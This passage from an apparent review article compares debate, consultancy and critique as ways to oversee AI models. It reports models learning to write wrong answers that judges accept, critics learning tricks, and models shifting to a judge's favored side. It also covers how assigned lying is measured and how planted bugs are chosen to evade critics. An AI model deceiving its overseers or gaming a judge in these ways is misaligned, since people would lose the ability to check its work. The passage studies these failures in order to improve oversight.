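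Accuracy rose at first, to a peak of 72.6 percent. As Roger predicted, solving the problem correctly was a good way to get the judge's approval early in training. With more training, accuracy fell while the reward kept climbing, because the generator was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that this happened in every setup they tried with a single model.

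In a second condition, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the fewer votes the solution got. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and then held up much better. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. Only the generator's first solution matters after training, so this condition uses debate as the commenter proposed, and it beat the version without a critic. The critic also learned tricks, such as writing in capitals about catastrophic flaws, and in early runs without a word limit it won almost every exchange.

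One result from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues supports Roger's view. They started with a generator prompted to be misaligned, and training it on the judge's reward still raised its accuracy, even without a critic. Such training can therefore make a model more truthful despite its instructions, at least for a while.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, sampled many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the one a weaker judge rated highest, which in effect simulates a model that perfectly predicts the judge's reaction. On programming problems, choosing from more samples lowered accuracy even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic removed this harm. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, choosing from more samples raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The test suggests that whether a judge's approval tracks accuracy depends heavily on the task, but it used only 28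 questions.

Consultants with assigned sides also learn a particular judge's weaknesses. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training increased how often the consultant convinced the judge, from 36 to 52 percent of cases. The trained consultants repeated themselves more and used strategies that worked on that judge but not on other models. By contrast, models trained to debate quoted more evidence from the text.

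A model that knows something about the judge may choose the answer the judge favors without being trained to do so. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded four models' positions on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then described a judge who was likely to disagree and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, in both consultancy and debate, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Putting the judge's expected opinion ahead of their own in this way would undermine open consultancy. However, the questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show models choosing falsehood over truth.

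### Measuring the incentive instead

Roger and Khan disagree about whether truth is more convincing than falsehood under a given method. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring exactly that. They define the agent score difference as

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model argues for that one. In their example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. With natural logarithms, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

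The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. Debate is an exception when identical debaters write their speeches simultaneously, because the transcript is the same whichever debater counts as the agent. The score difference then carries the same information as the judge's probability for the right answer.

Suppose a consultant produces the probabilities in the example. If a coin flip decides which answer it defends, the judge gives the right answer an average probability of 0.60 (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). If the consultant chooses the right answer 90 percent of the time, the average rises to 0.76. The score difference is 0.29 in both cases, so calculating it doesn't require guessing how often a future model will lie.

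The measure also reveals a flaw in OpenTrust, which scores well on accuracy even though its judge believes whatever the model argues. The judge would give probability 1 to a lie as well as to the truth, so the score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, and the model has no incentive to be truthful.

To predict what a model would do under a given incentive, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a softmax, a formula that turns differences in reward into probabilities of choosing each option. If *D* is the score difference, the model argues for the truth with probability

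*q* = e^(*D*/β) / (1 + e^(*D*/β))

The model responds less to reward as the parameter β, called the temperature, increases. With *D* = 0.29, the model chooses the truth 57 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 0.1. Regular and open consultancy are the two ends of this scale. An infinite β gives the coin flip of regular consultancy, and as β approaches zero, the model always takes the side with the higher reward, as Roger's open consultant does.

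At Roger's end of the scale, only the sign of *D* on each question matters. If lying scores slightly higher on a fifth of the questions, a pure reward-seeker answers all of those questions wrong, however large the average score difference is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report averages but suggest that future work examine the worst cases, since one successful lie could be catastrophic.

### The benchmark's results

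Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a language model. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The five agent models counted two versions of Claude 3.5 twice each, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 once.

They replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), so the score runs from −2 to 2. The last column below converts it into the average probability that the judge would give the right answer if half of the assigned answers were wrong.

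| Method | Score difference | Judge's average probability for the right answer, even split |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Judge with no help | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.59 |

Debate did best, though in the last column it was only 3 to 5 points better than giving the judge no help. Consultancy was far worse than no help. More persuasive agents were associated with larger score differences in debate, but there was no consistent pattern in consultancy.

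The conversion to the last column is exact, so this version of the score difference ranks methods in the same order as the judge's average probability under an even split. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, this score difference is twice Youden's J and ranks methods in the same order as balanced accuracy. The new measure is therefore closer to the even split than the criticism of the even split suggests.

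The logarithmic version can rank methods differently. Suppose one method yields probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and another yields 0.3 and 0.15. The second has the larger logarithmic difference (0.69 versus 0.29), but under an even split its judge gives the right answer an average probability of 0.575, compared with 0.60 for the first.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame consultancy's poor result on the conversation, which they think makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while they told the models in the debate and single-argument conditions to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. This difference in instructions could explain some of the gap.

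The score difference depends on how well a model lies when told to, not on how often it lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate deceptive behavior reasonably well. A weak imitation would make *p*(false) too low and the method look safer than it is. There is some reason to expect this, because Carro and colleagues found that models persuaded judges more often when defending positions they already held. A better formula also cannot show whether prompted lying resembles deception that a model has learned in training.

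## Experiments that order a model or person to defend a wrong answer

Many later comparisons of consultancy and debate copied the 2023 design of Michael and colleagues, who randomly assigned the answer each consultant had to defend. They meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the consultant deceives the judge half the time.

### Stories the judge cannot read

The hidden science fiction stories averaged about 28,000 characters. The experts (debaters and consultants) could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. Judges earned more points for putting more probability on the right answer and lost a few for each extra round.

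Michael and colleagues collected 413 debate and consultancy sessions. When the experts were people, judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. When the expert was GPT-4, judges were right in 78 percent of 87 debates and 80 percent of 76 consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

Judges did well in consultancies with GPT-4 because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. Judges were less accurate, at 74 percent, when GPT-4 defended the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot GPT-4's clumsy lies but still had doubts when they caught none.

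Debate was therefore more accurate with the more skilled experts, while consultancy was less accurate. The difference in skill may explain this, but people and GPT-4 also differ in other ways. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

The judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In 52 percent of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. In 46 percent of the human debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer overlooked or misused important evidence. As consultants and debaters become more skilled, the first problem should get worse and the second should become rarer.

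### Making the experts more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested this with language models on the same kind of hidden-story question. To make an expert more persuasive, they sampled up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a stand-in for the judge rated most convincing. They made this choice without the answer key, so it favored persuasive arguments whether the answer being defended was right or wrong.

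As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of having the right answer grew and judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because consultants with wrong answers improved more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues think ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, leaving them more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues later found that stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate and did not clearly increase the advantage of having the right answer.

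In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same questions, was right 76 percent of the time with debate and 54 percent with consultancy. Without any expert, people scored 60 percent and the model 48 percent, so even this adversarial form of consultancy helped people considerably. People made 74 percent of their mistakes in consultancy at least partly because they failed to extract evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer.

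### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who, unlike judges of unfamiliar stories, already had opinions on the subject. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held skeptical ones. GPT-4o argued about 121 fact-checked claims, citing sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies.

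Average accuracy barely changed in consultancy, but consultants persuaded many judges in both directions. Among judges who started out wrong and met a consultant arguing for the right answer, 75 percent ended up right, but only 49 percent of those who started out right were still right at the end after meeting a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Accuracy in consultancy fell from 63 to 56 percent for judges with mainstream views and rose from 59 to 64 percent for skeptical judges.

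The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a similar pattern on less familiar subjects. Its researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers called those who were right "grounded" and those who were wrong "erroneous", and kept the two groups about the same size. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, saw one debate or consultancy conducted by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

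Consultancy changed accuracy little among 80 people, from 51.25 percent before to 48.75 percent after. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among 92 people. Erroneous judges gained the most from debate, improving from 20 to 44 percent, while grounded judges improved from 62 to 70 percent.

Hearing a one-sided case can make judges much more confident without making them more accurate. Consultancy changed more judges' minds than debate did, but the changes nearly cancelled out, with about 20 percent of judges switching from wrong to right and 22.5 percent from right to wrong. In debate, the figures were about 21 and 4 percent. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debate.

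The debate group's initial accuracy was 10 points below the consultancy group's and worse than guessing, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. That can't be the whole explanation, because 35 percent of the debate judges who began wrong switched sides, compared with only 11 percent of those who began right. The evidence that debate improved people's judgments is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy, because the groups were so small that chance could easily have produced the 9-point gap in their final accuracy.

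### When debate makes a model judge worse

The same study tested language models as judges, with mixed results. When the researchers gave the models no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

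These judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from an argument for the truth but could still give up a correct answer after reading an argument for the falsehood. In the hidden-story experiments, a model judge starts near 50 percent accuracy and has much more room to improve. A fall in accuracy on familiar facts is therefore a sign that the judge is easily swayed, and is weaker evidence about how debate would work on questions the judge can't answer.

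The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true (from 91 to 93 percent) and less accurate when it was false (from 13 to 8 percent). Consultancy lowered Claude's accuracy from 92 to 75 percent with a true belief and raised it from 11 to 21 percent with a false one. Unlike Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate after debate when its assigned belief was false, improving from 4 to 20 percent. These results are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that sticks to a false belief may simply be obeying the instruction to hold it.

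Some model judges resist false arguments well. In the two stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, the verifier model rejected most of the prover's defenses of wrong answers.

### Why the assignment costs consultancy more than debate

In half of these consultancies, unlike in a debate, no one argues for the truth, so the judge has to find the flaw alone by questioning someone whose task is to hide it.

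Very persuasive consultants also make a low score unavoidable. Let *a* again be the rate at which judges accept right answers and *w* the rate at which they accept wrong ones. With an even split, the consultant wins a fraction (*a* + *w*)/2 of the sessions, and the judge is right in a fraction (*a* + 1 − *w*)/2. Because *a* can't exceed 1, it follows that

judge's accuracy ≤ 1.5 − consultant's win rate

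A consultant who wins 90 percent of the time limits the judge to 60 percent accuracy, and one who always wins limits the judge to 50 percent. Debate has no such limit, because when a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses, however persuasive they both are. Some of the harm from persuasive consultants therefore follows from arithmetic alone. Well below the limit, though, accuracy could rise or fall as consultants become more persuasive, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why Khan and colleagues saw consultants defending wrong answers improve more than those defending right ones.

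How much the assignment lowers judges' scores depends on how often the consultant would otherwise be wrong. The table below shows estimated judge scores if only a tenth of the consultants' answers had been wrong. The rates for Rahman and colleagues combine their results for judges who initially agreed and disagreed with the consultant. The value of *a* for human consultants assumes that exactly half of them had the wrong answer.

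| Consultants | *a* | *w* | Accuracy, half of answers wrong | Accuracy, a tenth wrong | Debate in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

When a tenth of the answers are wrong, consultancy with human experts matches debate, and consultancy with GPT-4o beats it by 9 points. In the COVID-19 study, the two methods would tie if about 30 percent of the consultant's answers were wrong. Consultancy with GPT-4 instead does worse when fewer answers are wrong, because its judges were better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones.

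These estimates show that debate's lead in these studies depends heavily on how often the experimenter makes the consultant defend a wrong answer. They assume that judges would behave the same at the new error share and that debate's score would not change. They don't show that consultancy is a good way to supervise a model. GPT-4o's judges accepted 63 percent of the falsehoods they heard, and a judge who always deferred would score 0.90 when a tenth of the answers are wrong.

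Elasky and colleagues, like Roger, object that the assignment can make consultancy an artificially weak baseline. But if the aim is to find out what happens when a model lies, *w* is the relevant number, and the assignment is an efficient way to measure it.

### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

These experiments are a good test of an oversight method only if the model or person argues convincingly for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded instead. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a model might admit the error in its own argument, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Models conceded less when arguing about long stories, which contain quotations that seem to support either answer, and this was one reason for using them. Even then, a small change to the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3 percent of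 questions.

When an expert concedes, the judge learns the answer, so concessions raise accuracy under both methods. Suppose a tenth of the experts with wrong answers concede, judges always notice, and concessions are equally likely whether the judge would otherwise have been right or wrong. Starting from the results with human experts (*w* = 0.40 in consultancy and 84 percent accuracy in debate), accuracy would rise by 2.0 points in consultancy and 1.6 in debate. The comparison between the methods would barely change, but both would look safer than they are. If every expert with a wrong answer conceded, judges would score 100 percent under either method, and the experiment would provide no information about a model willing to deceive.

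A model that lies poorly can skew the comparison between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at deception, which helped judges in consultancy, but it was also poor at finding evidence, which hurt them in debate. About 35 percent of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for people. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they gave human judges debates between weaker models. Wrong consultants were less convincing than GPT-4 Turbo had been, yet accuracy in debate was lower. Debate needs a competent debater arguing for the right answer, so a generally weak model can hide debate's benefits while making consultancy look better.

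Researchers can force a model to lie more consistently, but this may produce a lie that no deceiver would choose. In the October 2026 study, the experts had to argue in line with a general position, so that the two sides would not drift toward agreement. One expert had to defend the false statement that the United States supported research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s but then decided it was not viable. Under this rule, it also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent pointed to Concorde. A model trying to deceive would probably have conceded that Concorde existed and lied only about American policy. The self-play experiments tried another remedy, which was to train models to win.

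### Someone else's falsehood

In all of these studies, people or a dataset supplied the wrong answer, not the model defending it. Some wrong answers, for example, were the best distractors from the reading test. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers with 45 seconds did. These distractors are good at misleading someone who has skimmed the story, but the model has to mislead someone who hasn't seen it, and a quite different wrong answer could work better for that.

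Experiments with assigned answers therefore measure how well a judge copes with advocacy for a given falsehood. They can't measure how often a model would choose to defend a falsehood, or whether it would pick one that is easier to hide. Each story question originally had three wrong options, and the experimenters kept one. Suppose each option had an independent 40 percent chance of fooling the judge. A model that could foresee which options would work would then find one that fools the judge on 78 percent of questions (1 − 0.6³). Real options are not independent and models can't foresee this perfectly, but any skill at choosing would push *w* above the measured 40 percent.

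A model could also choose when to lie. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied much more from question to question when the consultant was wrong than when the consultant was right. Each question had only a few judgments, so some of this variation is noise. But if some falsehoods really are much easier to defend, a model that lies only in those cases will fool judges more often than the average rate. The October 2026 study describes its results as evidence about average cases, not about the worst claims a model could find.

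A model told to defend a wrong answer may not be lying. Carro and colleagues point out that lying requires believing that the claim is false, and a model may agree with the answer that the dataset marks as wrong. Such agreement could be fairly common with the stories. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated the official answer after their debates as completely ambiguous 10 percent of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3 percent. On such questions, a judge who sides with the "wrong" expert may have heard an honest argument.

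## Critique experiments with honest mistakes and planted errors

In most critique experiments, a critic comments on a fixed piece of text or code, and nobody defends the wrong answer. The result therefore depends heavily on how hard the flaws are to find. Some flaws are mistakes that models made while trying to be right. People or programs planted the others, and how they planted them strongly affects the test's difficulty.

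### Summaries written to mislead

The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues is mainly of historical interest now, because its models were far weaker than current ones. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticize such summaries. Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with the model's critiques available. The researchers told them to read only as much of the text as they needed.

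Labelers given critiques listed about 50 percent more flaws than labelers working alone. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but labelers with critiques also found more major and critical flaws.

Labelers may accept criticisms that are wrong, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. The misleading summaries help with this problem because their writers recorded the flaw they intended. Labelers found that flaw 27 percent of the time without critiques and 45 percent of the time with them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the same two figures. The paper's list of contributions instead gives the increase as 50 percent, although 45 is 67 percent more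 than 27. Both rates have a standard error of 5 points, so the data are compatible with either increase.

The writers of the misleading summaries also checked the labelers' criticisms. They accepted 71 percent of those made with the model's help and 73 percent of those made without it. The help led labelers to make more criticisms without making those criticisms noticeably less reliable.

Even with help, labelers missed the intended flaw more often than they found it. The flaws were also of a kind that an AI critic is well suited to finding. Saunders and colleagues asked for errors that would take a reader a long time to notice, such as a contradiction of a detail buried in the text. That is a good way to fool a person who is skimming, but the critic was given the whole text. Someone trying to fool the critic might have chosen a different flaw.

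The experiment measured how many flaws labelers found and did not collect verdicts, so it provides neither *a* nor *w*. Labelers with critiques also found more flaws in the honest, human-written summaries. Those summaries have no answer key, so no one can tell how many of the extra flaws were real.

### Bugs hidden from a critic

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code, largely on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed code without help. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

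The paper plots these catch rates in a bar chart without giving the numbers, except for one hard subset. The researchers had trained a separate model to recognize altered code. In the 10 percent of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time.

Contractors also compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's more than 80 percent of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT to a person 62.8 percent of the time, CriticGPT to ChatGPT 62.7 percent of the time, and a person working with CriticGPT to a person working alone 60.4 percent of the time. The first two figures both round to 63 percent, which is why the paper's abstract gives 63 percent for CriticGPT against people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024)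 gives 63 percent for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.

The preference rate doesn't directly measure how often a critic catches bugs. Raters were asked to favor critiques that were accurate, complete and concise, so CriticGPT could catch the real bug and still lose because it also reported one that didn't exist. Its lead was probably smaller on natural bugs partly because a human rater had already caught every one of them.

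The contractors selected inserted bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts, but nobody had to check whether a second person would miss them. This rule was lenient, because a critic that catches a particular bug 80 percent of the time will miss it at least once in three attempts about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). The experiment therefore shows that critics can beat people on bugs that somebody made a moderate effort to hide from a critic, but it didn't test bugs chosen to fool both the critic and the person it is helping.

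CriticGPT also had the advantage of training on the same kind of bug. But ChatGPT beat the contractors without that training, so the training can't be the whole explanation. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did poorly mainly because they wrote short reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved.

Training on inserted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs, which made it relatively weaker on natural bugs. An adversarial generator could exploit such a gap to hide an error.

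### Errors that people had overlooked

People most need help finding the natural errors that they miss. To look for such errors, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor concluded that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6 percent of the time.

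The difference between 24 and 6 percent probably overstates how much a critique helps a person reviewing a given answer. The contractors with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged, which probably contained more errors. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. But the result is good evidence that critics can find natural errors that a human rater has missed.

The same researchers had less success when they measured judges' accuracy directly. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming contest problems, each with one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy.

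McAleese and colleagues suspect this happened because the generator had many attempts at each problem, while the critic wrote a single critique of each solution. The critic could not spot the bugs, even though they were natural errors. A strong generator working on a hard problem can therefore defeat a critic without intending to deceive it.

### Automatic mutations in hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared inserted and natural errors on the same designs. Twelve AI models reviewed code written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each saw a specification and one piece of code, and had to decide, without running the code, whether it was correct.

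For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version and two buggy ones. One bug was a real failure by a code-writing model, and the other was a mutation, a small change made by a program, such as swapping an operator or flipping a comparison. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 mutations (1.8 percent). They wrongly rejected about the same share of correct code in both conditions, 22 and 21 percent, so they weren't simply more suspicious of the mutated code.

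The 504 judgments in each condition come from 12 reviewers looking at the same 42 bugs, so a few very hard bugs could account for many of the misses. The result doesn't depend on one weak reviewer, though. Llama 3.3 70B, the least accurate model, missed 9 of the real bugs and 4 of the mutations. The other 11 reviewers missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutations, out of 462 judgments in each condition.

Mahmud suggests that a mutation is easier to see because it changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code the model generated to look right. This explanation is plausible but untested.

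If half of the code is wrong, lowering *w* from 0.056 to 0.018 raises accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. False alarms lowered accuracy much more. On the main set of 114 designs, the reviewers accepted buggy code 59 times and rejected correct code 325 times. GPT-4.1 missed only 2 of the 114 buggy versions but rejected 67 of the 114 correct ones, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test set of only buggy code.

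Labels for natural errors are also less reliable. Mahmud started with 120 designs and found that six of the "buggy" versions had no fault in their logic. They failed the tests only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses, so half of the reviewers' apparent mistakes on buggy code were labeling errors.

The reviewers included recent models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but most of the buggy code came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a much older model. The benchmark therefore tests current critics on the mistakes of a weaker generator. Mistakes by current models may be harder to find. In the 2022 experiment, the share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw was under 15 percent for the weakest model and over 30 percent for the strongest. However, Saunders and colleagues found that critiquing ability improved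 faster than the summaries became harder to criticize.

### What makes an inserted error hard to find

McAleese and colleagues found inserted bugs harder than natural ones, and Mahmud found them easier. These results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of inserted and natural bugs. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors tried to make the inserted bugs subtle and tested them against a critic, and the natural bugs were ones that a person had already caught. In Mahmud's hardware study, a program inserted each bug by changing one symbol, without checking whether anyone would notice, and the natural bugs only had to fail a simulation. Whether an error is natural or inserted is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless we also know how the researchers chose it.

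Software engineers have had the same problem with seeded faults, the bugs they insert into programs to test their bug-finding tools. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) tested eight fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. The experiments used more than 80 years of processor time. Across 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 inserted bugs. Some of those programs also contained a total of 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none.

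The location of the bugs is a likely reason. The insertion tools put most bugs along the path that a program normally follows, which fuzzers reach quickly, while the natural bugs tended to be elsewhere. In one program, the bugs were instead at the edge of the code that earlier testing had reached, and the fuzzers found only 1 of 97. Some of the 97 may have been impossible to trigger, so this result doesn't prove that location alone makes a bug hard to find.

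Fuzzers could also exploit the fact that many inserted bugs caused a crash when part of the input matched a fixed value. Trying values that appeared in the program was an effective way to find these bugs. CriticGPT similarly specialized in the errors that contractors tended to insert. In both cases, a tool can get better at finding inserted bugs without improving as much at finding natural ones.

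The type of error also affects scores. In *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert 18 types of bugs into solutions to programming problems, then tested whether models could repair the code, which is a different task from criticizing it. GPT-4 repaired 94 percent of the programs with a missing colon, 63 percent of those with a wrong variable and 56 percent of those with four bugs. An experimenter could therefore raise or lower the average score by changing the mix of bugs.

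Three programmers checked a sample of these bugs and judged that 93 percent resembled bugs from real debugging. But a realistic bug can still be easy to catch. A missing colon is a common mistake, but it usually stops the program from running, so it would not help a generator get an error past a judge.

Researchers can also tailor bugs to a particular detector. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much weight a model placed on each statement in a piece of code, then asked a language model to insert bugs only into the statements with the least weight. These bugs raised the share that bug-detection models missed by as much as 40.53 percent compared with bugs from two other tools. In a study with 97 participants, people also found it harder to tell whether the altered code was buggy.

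The detectors in that study were classifiers that label code as buggy or not, and a modern critic that reasons through the code may be harder to fool this way. The method still models a deceptive generator more closely than blind mutation does, because it puts errors where a particular detector is least likely to detect them.

### Five datasets with different error sources

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al., 2025) is a collection of five datasets for testing critics and other oversight methods. Experts checked the answers in each dataset, and most of the flawed answers come with a record of what is wrong. The datasets cover most of the error sources in critique and debate research.

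| Dataset and subject | Source of the flawed answers | Selection or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA, medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes | Chosen so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80 percent of the questions |
| Modified TheoremQA, mathematics and science | Errors that GPT-4 inserted into experts' solutions | People reviewed and revised the errors |
| GPQA Diamond Plus, science | Deceptive arguments for a wrong answer, drafted by GPT-4 | Experts modified most of the drafts, aiming to fool non-experts |
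| Python650, programming | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted into working code | Kept only if GPT-4 then failed to spot them |
| CELS, law, surgery and Lojban | Arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for each of two opposing answers | None; experts checked every sentence |

Only the medical dataset consists entirely of natural errors. The Python bugs, like those of McAleese and colleagues, were selected to be hard for a critic to find, though here the same model inserted the bugs and tried to find them. Recchia and colleagues aimed the science arguments at the judge instead, telling their experts that the arguments should fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

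This variety helps test whether a method works on more than one kind of error, but it can't show which kind is harder, because the subject changes along with the error source. A critic that does better on the Python bugs than on the medical mistakes may be better at Python than at medicine. Separating the effects of subject and error source would require several kinds of error on the same questions, as in Mahmud's 42 designs.

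The medical dataset also has uncertain labels. For 97 of its 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed the question chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these as unreliable and left them out of their main results. Choosing questions that a strong model gets "wrong" is likely to pick up some with a faulty answer key.

The clinicians' reviews also give some evidence of how reviewers respond when they learn how unreliable a generator is. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model was right only 20 percent of the time. One clinician, who reviewed every question, then agreed with the model 58 percent of the time, down from 69, and with the answer key 58 percent of the time, up from 46. The other clinicians, who shared the second review of each question, hardly changed. This evidence is weak because the questions before and after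 the warning were different, but it suggests that a warning may affect some judges much more than others.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A critic can help a judge only if it can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models recognized flaws that their critiques left out. They had trained each model both to write critiques and to estimate whether an answer contained a flaw. They sampled two answers to the same question and picked the better one in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticized both answers, and they kept the one with the less severe valid criticism. For the summaries, people judged the severity.

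If a model's yes-or-no estimate picks better answers than its critiques do, the model seems to detect problems that it doesn't explain. The estimates did better on summaries and on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension questions. As models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same. OpenAI concluded that the models could detect some problems that they couldn't or didn't explain.

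The gap has other possible explanations. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognize a careless labeler's writing style and predict that the answer is flawed without detecting any particular flaw. The comparison also favors critiques in one respect, because something outside the model checks whether each one is valid. The size of the gap is therefore a rough measure of the flaws a model can detect but does not describe.

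People also sometimes recognize that an argument is wrong but describe a different error from the reference reviewer. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts read arguments about whether Python programs worked. They recognized 92 percent of the misleading arguments as wrong, but described the same error as the reference reviewer 60 percent of the time. With legal arguments, they recognized 82 percent of the flawed sentences and matched the reference description for 59 percent. Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes by the experts, since one argument can contain several errors and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched.

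The experts did worst, at 26 percent, on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. In these cases, readers can't tell from the verdict that the reasoning is flawed.

When the best current models correctly call a short piece of code buggy, they now usually name the real defect too. Mahmud checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, using a panel of AI judges and some human review, and found that 94 percent named the real defect. Weaker reviewers did much worse. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74 percent of the buggy code as buggy but correctly explained only 41 percent of it. A judge relying on that model would often reject buggy code for a false reason, and could easily change their mind after checking that reason.

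### Generators that hide errors or argue back

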